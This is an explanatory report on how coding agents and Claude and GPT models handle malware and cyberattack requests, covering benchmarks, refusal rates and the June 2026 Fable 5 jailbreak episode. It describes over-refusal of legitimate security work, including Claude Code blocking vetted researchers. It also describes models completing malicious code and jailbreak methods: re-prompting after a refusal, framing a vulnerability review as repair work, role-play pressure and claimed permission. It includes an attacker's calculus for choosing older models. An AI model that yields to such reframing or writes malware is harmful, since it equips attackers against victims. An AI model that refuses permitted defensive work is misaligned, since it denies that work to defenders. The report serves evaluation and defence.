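The test has three settings, which represent a naive, a capable and an expert attacker. In the first, the agent starts in an empty folder and receives one of 182 written requests for a malicious program. Some requests name the type of attack, while others only describe what the program should do. In the second, the folder holds one of 100 malicious code files with a piece missing, and the agent has to complete it. In the third, the folder holds a project of several files in which one function (a block of code that does a particular job) is empty. An uncensored model wrote these projects, and the researchers kept the 180 that passed an automated malware analysis and a manual check.

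One of the projects is a computer virus missing the function that infects a folder. The agent has full access to the project but restricted access to the network. When it stops, an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides whether it refused. An empty function counts as a refusal. If the agent has filled it in, the judge then decides whether the result is harmful. A completed function counts as harmful even if it would be innocent by itself, because it completes a virus. Next, the code goes through a check for syntax errors. Finally, a second agent tries to run the virus in an isolated environment and records whether it finishes without an error.

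Code must pass each stage to reach the next, and every rate is a share of all the requests in that setting. In the single-file setting, for example, GPT-4.1 complied with 98 percent of the requests but produced running malware for only 7 percent.

The researchers labeled 100 outputs themselves and disagreed with the AI judge on only three. The rule about empty functions is a bigger problem, because an agent that tries to write the missing code and fails looks like one that refused. In the single-file setting, about half of the runs included a failed attempt to write the missing code, and in about 11 percent the agent never succeeded.

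### Results by setting and model

The six models tested in all three settings complied, on average, with 56 percent of the requests in an empty folder, 78 percent with a single file and 84 percent with a larger project. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful code and the percentage that led to harmful code that ran.

| Model | Empty folder: harmful | Empty folder: runs | Single file: harmful | Single file: runs | Several files: harmful | Several files: runs |
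|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 19 | 88 | 7 | 91 | 44 |
| OpenAI o1 | 23 | 10 | 53 | 4 | 61 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 42 | 84 | 3 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49 | 34 | 94 | 8 | 87 | 43 |
| Mistral Large | 74 | 41 | 55 | 4 | 73 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 23 | 53 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| Average | 54 | 28 | 71 | 4 | 74 | 31 |

Saha and colleagues report a slightly higher average of 58 percent harmful code for the empty folder, because that average includes a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, which is missing from their results for the other two settings.

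Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 and o1 resisted best when they started from an empty folder, and existing code affected them most. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B produced harmful code less often with a single file than in an empty folder. Saha and colleagues attribute this to trouble inserting the code, so it probably doesn't mean that these two models were more cautious.

The same problem helps explain why so little of the single-file malware ran. Agents left the missing code unwritten or edited the file incorrectly, and the finished programs often lacked other code they depended on. The larger projects already contained most of what a program needs to start, and nearly a third of the requests involving them produced malware that ran.

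The wording of the requests also affected the results. In the empty folder, GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15 percent of the requests that named an attack and 49 percent of those that only described one. For Qwen3, the rates were 26 and 72 percent.

### Why a codebase lowers refusals

RMCBench, the 2024 test from which JAWS-Bench takes its written requests and single files, had already found a similar difference. The eleven models it tested refused about 40 percent of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 12 percent of requests that came with existing code, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026).

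One likely reason is that the user no longer has to describe the malware, as they would to a chatbot, so the request gives the model less to refuse. A user with a half-finished project only has to ask for the missing function, as programmers often do with harmless projects. The evidence of malice is in the files, possibly spread across several, and the model has to piece it together while working on what looks like a routine task.

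Running a model in a coding agent's loop can also weaken its refusals. Saha and colleagues sent the requests that named an attack to seven models, first directly and then through a coding agent. The average share that led to harmful output rose from 31 to 45 percent. In some of the agent's logs, the model first refused, and the harness automatically prompted it to continue. The model then offered an "educational" demonstration, which it expanded into a complete program over the following steps. But GPT-4.1's share fell from 34 to 15 percent, partly because it asked clarifying questions that nobody answered.

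Some of this increase therefore comes from how the researchers set up the agent. A product that stopped at the first refusal would not have this weakness, although a persistent user can push a model to continue, as the harness did.

The gap in unsafe responses between chat and coding can be much larger. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) report that four Claude and Gemini models gave 8 unsafe responses out of 816 in direct chat and 816 out of 816 in a coding workflow.

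Unlike dual-use requests, the larger JAWS-Bench projects contain clear evidence of their purpose. An automated analysis had classified all 180 projects as malicious, so an agent that read the files could in principle have recognized this too. When Saha and colleagues told agents to check both the request and the files for possible harm before starting, compliance on the larger projects fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models tested, but barely changed for Qwen3. At least some of the models could apparently recognize malware when told to look for it.

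Agents have more trouble recognizing a harmful request when the user doesn't state its purpose and each operation is legitimate by itself. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on about 2,200 such requests in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*. Checking every step the agent took caught considerably more misuse than relying on the model to refuse at the start, but still missed a substantial share. Asking the model to imagine its actions and their consequences beforehand also helped, but less than checking every step.

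### Newer agents

Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table, none of which is a Claude model. Saha and colleagues also ran the written requests through Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a newer model at the time. It complied with 41 percent of them and produced harmful code for 28 percent.

Later tests use different requests and scoring rules, so their results can't be compared with these to show a trend. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen sets of malicious coding requests, including JAWS-Bench, and concluded that the refusal rates from these sets measure different things. None of the thirteen included a standard measure of how well raters agreed on what counted as a refusal.

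*SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of six models in coding agents. Without added defenses, the models refused 32.5 percent of malware requests on average. Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 79 percent and Nemotron Nano, a small model from Nvidia, refused none. Refusal rates also depended on the agent software, and its effect differed between models. Across the same three programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 14, 29 and 38 percent of the requests, while Seed 1.6 Flash refused 36, 28 and 4 percent.

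Wu and colleagues also counted refusals separately from failed attempts, which JAWS-Bench doesn't always do. The distinction mattered for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With one set of added security instructions, only 7 percent of attempts to have it carry out harmful actions succeeded, but the model refused just 0.1 percent of them. In nearly all the other cases it tried and failed, and a more capable model might not fail.

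None of these six is a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) included several models closer to that level, but tested whether they would attack websites, not whether they would write malware. The researchers wanted each agent to inspect its target first, then help if the target was a dummy and refuse if it belonged to a hospital, government body, power grid or transport system.

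The agents refused some harmless tasks and accepted some harmful ones. When a dummy server had a real organization's web address, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. When the researchers planted vulnerable pages within real websites, neither Claude model ever refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62 percent of the time. An agent examined the real site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Jones and colleagues think the models rely too heavily on the address they are given.

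### What running code proves

Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that tests should score requests for malicious software separately from requests for knowledge about it, because the software is ready to use. JAWS-Bench goes further and measures how much of the software runs to completion.

Running without errors in the test doesn't show that the software would work against a victim. The final stage checks for errors, and an AI model judges whether the code is harmful by reading it. The test has no antivirus program to get past and no defender watching the network, so spyware that finishes without an error may still be useless on a well-protected computer.

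The larger projects are also a weak measure of how much capability a user gains, even though they produced the most running malware, because whoever supplies one already has the whole program except for a single function. The empty folder is a better guide to what a beginner could get, since the agent has to write everything. In the empty-folder test, 28 percent of the requests led to harmful code that ran.

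JAWS-Bench also leaves out account monitoring, which might get a real attacker banned after a few such requests. Tests differ in which safeguards they include. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the providers' safety classifiers switched off to measure the models' raw capabilities. Such a test can't measure how often the public versions would block a request.

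Other omissions make the models look safer than they would be against a real attacker. Each JAWS-Bench task ran only once, and no human argued with the agent after a refusal. The attackers whose logs became public in 2026 rephrased their requests and had agents fix code that didn't work. So the test could overstate or understate how often a real attacker would get malware that runs. The scores are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions or checking whether a new defense helps.

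### Refusals of legitimate work

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on JAWS-Bench. Researchers can detect excessive refusal by giving the same agent legitimate requests and counting how many it refuses. CyberSecEval 2, a test suite that Meta released in 2024, measures this false refusal rate with harmless security questions. Saha and colleagues tried their added instruction only on malicious projects, so its effect on legitimate requests is unknown.

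How often an agent refuses legitimate requests depends heavily on which requests are tested. Wu and colleagues gave their defended agents 731 ordinary software tasks, and the agents refused only 0.14 percent on safety grounds. This is reassuring for most programmers, but those tasks look much less like attacks than a security defender's work does.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on a more demanding sample of 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12 percent of requests overall, with vague or evasive answers counted as refusals. The rate was 34 percent for requests to analyze malware and 44 percent for requests to harden a system against attack.

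Students who said they had permission were refused 22 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for those who didn't say so. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 14 percent. The statements themselves therefore seem to have made the models more likely to refuse, so the gap isn't explained only by students mentioning permission when they asked for riskier things. In the 2026 session logs, claims of permission often worked for attackers, but those attackers used newer models and kept trying after a refusal, while the competition data contains only single exchanges. If both findings hold for current models, claiming permission can make an honest user's single request more likely to be refused and still help a criminal who persists.

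*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes relying less on what users say about themselves. Developers would weigh how much a request contributes to an attack, and how dangerous that attack would be, against how much the answer would help defenders and how often they need it. Some cases would still be hard to decide, since work such as writing exploits can greatly help both attackers and defenders.

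Recent Claude models still refuse some legitimate security work. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps and demonstrate them with working exploits. Claude Code refused or was blocked by the provider in 25 percent of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 percent with Opus 5, although Anthropic had approved the researchers for vetted access. Agents using GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had no refusals or blocks.

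In 11 of the 66 runs in which Claude Code refused, it still produced a working exploit, either by saving it before the refusal or by carrying on afterwards. Counting those runs only as refusals would make the agent look safer and less useful than it was.

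## Older Claude models that stayed on sale after newer ones were hardened

Anthropic's newer models generally resist jailbreaks better than its older ones, but the company still sells many of the older ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic won't retire it before February 2027, according to Dubach (2026). Customers could still use Opus 3, a 2024 model, in August 2026. An attacker who can't get past the newest model's safeguards may therefore do better with an older one, if it is capable enough for the task.

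The evidence for this gap comes from a security vendor, a news outlet and the makers' own tests. These sources measured different things, and some of their results show no gap.

### 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks

0DIN pays researchers who report jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems. It keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and runs all of them against each new model. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

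The number of known jailbreaks fell by 30 percent between the two Opus models and by 88 percent between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Age doesn't explain the larger drop well, because Opus 4.8 was still the newest Opus at the time. Fable 5 belonged to a more powerful class of models that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the company released it after becoming confident in new guardrails. Much of the drop may come from protection that Anthropic built specifically for its most capable model. Anyone who chose the newest Opus in June 2026 still got a model with 91 known jailbreaks.

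The counts also can't be turned into rates, because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue. A jailbreak that unlocks something trivial seems to count as much as one that unlocks ransomware. The test of Fable 5 was also short. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and suspended access on June 12, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. Hall calls 11 a minimum and expects the number to rise. If 0DIN had longer to test the two Opus models, the comparison makes Fable 5 look better than it should.

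A catalogue of known jailbreaks also tends to favour new models, because techniques usually enter it after working on an earlier model, and developers can train the next one against any they know about. A fall in the number of techniques that work might only show that Anthropic fixes reported problems. It doesn't show how Fable 5 would handle a new technique. But many attackers copy what they find online, and for them the number of old techniques that still work matters a great deal.

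0DIN also sells a tool for running this kind of test, and Hall's post advertises it. The company benefits from showing that even a well-protected model fails. It has less to gain from exaggerating how much Anthropic's models have improved, so the direction of the trend is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

### TechCrunch's test with sexual content

In August 2026, TechCrunch tested whether Claude models obey Anthropic's ban on explicit sexual content. According to Antipov's *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости* (2026), a Russian account of the test, Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests without a jailbreak. The reporters found similar problems with Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5.

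A British researcher had also given TechCrunch a technique for wearing down the model's refusals by accusing it of unfairness during a role play. The reporters reproduced it five times. In a separate scenario, Claude first refused a request, then complied after some persuasion. Opus 4.7 and later models, up to Opus 5, resisted the technique. An independent AI safety specialist reviewed the reporters' method and considered it sound.

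Ten requests are a small sample, but a model that reliably refused such requests would probably not have accepted all ten. The implications for hacking are less clear. Anthropic told TechCrunch that a bypass for adult content doesn't imply a weakness in the systems that guard against more dangerous requests. It had also said in July that prohibited content ranges from harmless to harmful, and that it sometimes only increases monitoring for the mildest cases, according to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026). Opus 4.6 may have complied partly because Anthropic cared less about this rule than about others.

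The test shows that a model can stay on sale with a weakness that its maker has fixed in later models. Many people were still using the affected models. On one day in August, Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Haiku 4.5 handled about 5 million on its busiest day that month. Microsoft and Amazon also offered both models on their cloud platforms.

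### Refusal scores by generation

The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 describes the model's abilities and safety test results, and compares four models on malicious coding requests. In one test, Anthropic gave each model coding tools and 150 prohibited requests, without additional safeguards. Opus 4.6 refused 99.3 percent, Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7 percent, and Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused all of them. Anthropic considers this test saturated, meaning the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models.

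A different test, set in Claude Code, separates them better. It has 49 malicious prompts, on subjects such as malware and secretly monitoring people, and 61 that are dual-use or harmless. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, then repeated the whole test with two extra protections. One is a set of additional standing instructions from Claude Code. The other reminds the model, whenever it reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. The table lists the models by release date and gives percentages.

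| Model | Malicious prompts refused | With extra protections | Dual-use and harmless prompts completed | With extra protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 63.1 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 69.4 | 96.7 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 77.8 | 97.4 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 83.2 | 99.6 | 91.8 | 95.6 |

Without the extra protections, each model refused more malicious prompts than the one released before it. But Sonnet, Haiku and Opus models differ in size as well as age, so only the two Opus models allow a fair comparison between generations. Their refusal rates differ by about five percentage points.

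Sonnet 4.5 with the extra protections refused more often than the newer Opus 4.6 did without them. With the protections, all four models also completed more of the dual-use and harmless prompts. A provider can therefore make an older model considerably safer without retraining it. However, both protections are part of Claude Code, so someone who uses the same model with other agent software may not get them.

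Small differences between refusal rates near 100 percent can still matter to an attacker. With the extra protections, Opus 4.6 failed to refuse in about 2 of 490 runs and Sonnet 4.5 in about 24. Someone who keeps trying would get past Sonnet 4.5's refusals much sooner. But the test, like JAWS-Bench, uses fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure what happens when a user argues with the model after a refusal.

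Progress also depended on the type of misuse. When Anthropic asked models to carry out harmful tasks by operating a computer, such as collecting personal data without permission, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused about 88 percent of the time. Resistance to prompt injection, which protects honest users but does little to stop malicious ones, improved far more. An automated attacker with 200 attempts to hijack a coding agent achieved up to 87.5 percent of its goals against Sonnet 4.5, up to 17.5 percent against Opus 4.5, and none against Opus 4.6.

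OpenAI's newer models haven't always refused more. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of safe responses to the most severe category of biology requests was 90.0 percent for GPT-5.2, 96.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI describes the latest change as a slight regression.

Over the same four generations, the share of harmless biology requests that the models did not refuse was 84.8, 69.6, 91.7 and 98.9 percent, in order. GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four on severe requests, but it refused almost a third of the harmless ones. OpenAI has since made its models more willing to help with legitimate work and uses other safeguards, including classifiers, to catch dangerous responses. These figures cover only biology, so they don't show how refusals of malicious coding changed. But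 in a separate test of jailbreaks against the models without classifiers, Sol also performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

### Why older models are often easier to misuse

Because Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed after release, the Opus 4.6 that TechCrunch tested in August had the same safety training as in February. Fixed weights let customers build a product on a model without worrying that its behaviour will suddenly change.

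Other companies can update older models after release. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models come from recent versions of those models, so the scores may differ from those it published at launch. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the updating concerned safety.

Classifiers can protect an old model too, but makers tend to reserve the strictest ones for their most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, all with classifiers that check conversations. Only the two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while another system checks it.

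OpenAI has to train and adjust these classifiers separately for each model because internal activity differs between models. Extending them to every older model would take more work and block more harmless requests. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that this can cause trouble for honest users. It therefore lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

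Giving a less capable model fewer protections is reasonable as long as it really can't do much harm. Luna came out with Sol, so its weaker protections reflect its lower capability, not its age. An older flagship can also end up with weaker protections than the newest model. It may have had the strictest safeguards available when it was new, but unless the provider upgrades them, it falls behind when a stronger model arrives with better ones.

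Jailbreak techniques also accumulate. Once one is published, anyone can try it on every model still on sale. A developer can prepare its next model for the techniques known by then, but an older model with fixed weights is also exposed to all the later ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Public techniques that still work on some of the most advanced models are likely to work on many older ones too.

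Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Accumulated techniques are therefore most dangerous for models that no longer receive new defenses.

### Which models attackers used in 2026

If weaker safeguards attract attackers, most misuse should involve the less protected models. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report seems to fit this, since only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. That case involved illicit distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another without permission. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker.

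But attackers had little opportunity to use them. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, which ended in August, and Mythos was never open to everyone. Anthropic also needs time to find and investigate misuse, so the report might not include attacks that began with Fable 5 in July or August.

Price may also have led attackers to choose Opus 4.6 over Fable 5.1, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose an old Opus over a new one. Opus 4.6 costs $5 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $25 for every million the model writes. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much, at $10 and $50. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, which is 20 percent less than Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore cost the same as Opus 4.6, and since September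 2026 Opus 4.6 has been more expensive than the newest Opus. Attackers who use stolen API keys don't pay for any of these models.

The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic names the model families attackers used but usually not the generations, so "Opus" could mean Opus 4.5 or Opus 5. Many of the attackers may have used the newest model they could get. The novice who broke into fourteen companies, for example, got past the safeguards of models that had only just been replaced, so he didn't need to look for much older ones.

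Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says that they aren't typical, so the report can't show how misuse is distributed among the models. It is good evidence that Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were useful enough for serious crimes, including espionage and large-scale data theft, but weak evidence that attackers deliberately look for old models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and other new models that failed

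Some very new models have also been jailbroken. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards in several rounds. According to the system card, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and didn't seem to make the model less capable, as jailbreaks sometimes do.

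Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. A criminal without this access would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

The institute had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which The Decoder reports took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The two results don't show whether Sol was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI gave the testers unusually extensive access to Sol's safeguards.

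OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking systems turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With them turned on, it solved 10 percent, and after OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. But the institute's testers still found other ways past the safeguards, so blocking the strongest known jailbreak doesn't mean that the model is secure.

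This is consistent with 0DIN's count, because a new model can resist most public techniques and still fail against experts who develop new techniques. For now, resistance to public techniques probably protects newer models against a large share of attackers, because most attackers in the 2026 session logs relied on simple claims of permission and gradual rewording.

### When an old model is the better choice for an attacker

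An attacker needs a way past a model's safeguards and a model that can do the work. Suppose a bypass works 60 percent of the time on an old model, which, once bypassed, completes 30 percent of the attacker's tasks. The attacker's chance of success is 60 percent times 30 percent, or 18 percent. If a new model completes 70 percent of the tasks but the bypass works only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to 3.5 percent. The table shows how the result changes under different conditions, using the same invented numbers.

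| Situation | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models can do the task | 60% × 30% = 18% | 5% × 70% = 3.5% |
| Only the new model can do the task | 60% × 0% = 0% | 5% × 70% = 3.5% |
| The attacker has a bypass that always works on both | 100% × 30% = 30% | 100% × 70% = 70% |
| The old model gets equally strong safeguards | 5% × 30% = 1.5% | 5% × 70% = 3.5% |

In the first situation, the old model is about five times as useful to the attacker, even though it is much less capable, because the bypass is twelve times as likely to work on it. The new model would be the better choice only if it were more than twelve times as likely to complete the task. Since the new model's success rate is 70 percent, the old one would have to complete fewer than about 6 percent of the tasks.

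Real differences in ability vary a lot with the task. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95 percent of expert-level cyber tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 85 percent. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The larger gap is a factor of 3.5, far below twelve. If the bypass rates were anything like the invented ones, an attacker would be better off with the older model in both tests.

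An old model's weak safeguards don't help an attacker with tasks that only the newest model can do. For those tasks, the attacker has to accept the 3.5 percent or find a better bypass. They may well include the most dangerous tasks, such as attacks on well-defended systems, so the newest model's safeguards deserve special attention. Much ordinary cybercrime is less demanding. The attackers in the 2026 logs often used publicly known flaws and weak passwords, which older models can also exploit.

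The calculation covers a single attempt. If attempts were independent and the provider never closed the account, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after four attempts with the old model or twenty with the new one. Twenty attempts aren't many for an automated agent, but they give account monitoring more chances to detect the misuse, which is one reason a low bypass rate is useful even if it isn't zero.

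A long attack can also require many requests. If each of ten steps needed its own bypass, the chance of getting through all ten on the old model would be about 0.6 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single bypass. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to explain why universal jailbreaks worry it more than narrow ones. A universal jailbreak can work for the whole attack. An attacker with a reliable one would do best with the most capable model available, as the third row of the table shows.

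Upgrading the old model's safeguards reduces the attacker's chance of success on that model from 18 percent to 1.5 percent. The attacker could then switch to the new model, so their best remaining chance is 3.5 percent. Withdrawing the old model from sale would have the same effect. The upgrade would let existing customers keep using the old model, but with more false alarms.

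## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak. Older models that could do the same work stayed on sale. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

### From the release to the shutdown

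Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation and passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

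The tests before the launch had mostly gone well. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. One external partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

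On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power, has not explained why it tested the model. Some accounts say the government's subsequent order was triggered by a different jailbreak, which had gone viral. Anthropic and a person close to the White House who spoke to the news outlet Semafor both trace the order to the Amazon report.

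On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic didn't comply, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and got its last reply shortly before 10 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

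The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Under US export rules, releasing a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the US, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

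### What the Amazon researchers had found

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public description of the Amazon report. Its author, Katie Moussouris, runs the company and helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion.

The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, it refused. They then presented the job as ordinary repair work, and the model complied. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

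A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to learn where a program is vulnerable. But the researchers already knew about the flaws they used in their test. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

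Anthropic's account became slightly less reassuring over time. On June 12, the company said that Fable 5 had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities in a demonstration. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic still classed the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work. That classification is easy to accept for the repairs but more debatable for the exploit code, because Anthropic's own scheme puts writing exploits in the high-risk group. However, this is another dual-use case, since defenders also write such code to confirm that a repair works.

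### Eight other models and the same exploit

During the shutdown, Anthropic checked whether other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. It tested five of its own models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's least powerful family of models and was eight months old at the time.

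Anthropic also reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, though it names only Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no capability beyond what they could already get from Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran the comparison while trying to get its product back on the market, and it hasn't said how many attempts each model needed or how much help each one received. The comparison also covered only one exploit. It shows that the Amazon researchers hadn't obtained anything special from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that someone could obtain more with a similar technique on harder code.

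Even so, it is strange that the order removed the newest and best-protected model but left easier options for anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon report described. After the shutdown, programs that tried to reach Fable 5 received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could write the exploit. Customers could also still use Opus 4.6, which, according to Anthropic's launch post, has no cyber safeguards that block requests.

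An administration official told Axios that the government did not view other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This reasoning makes some sense. A full jailbreak of Haiku 4.5 gives someone only the abilities of Haiku 4.5, while a full jailbreak of Fable 5 would give them Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be more worrying than an old model with no safeguards, if that gap could lead to a larger one.

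The disagreement is about that last condition. Anthropic found that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, and Kahn notes that it did not unlock the model's most dangerous skill, linking several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. Officials did not have two weeks of test results when they issued the order. According to Axios, Anthropic told them that other models could achieve the same result, but only after the government had told the company that the export rules were coming.

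This reasoning also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users had already passed Anthropic's vetting and had the cyber abilities without a jailbreak, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers gave them nothing new. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes a Semafor report of another motive, the White House's suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when discussing the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China. If the suspicion played a role, a restriction on foreign users makes more sense, though a ban on every foreign national was far broader than the problem.

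### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separated the consumer model from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate such a weapon had to be considered serious.

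Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before issuing the order and that Anthropic did not do so, but they disagree about how much Anthropic knew. The company says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have paused access that afternoon, but it could not have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, since the eventual classifier took about two weeks.

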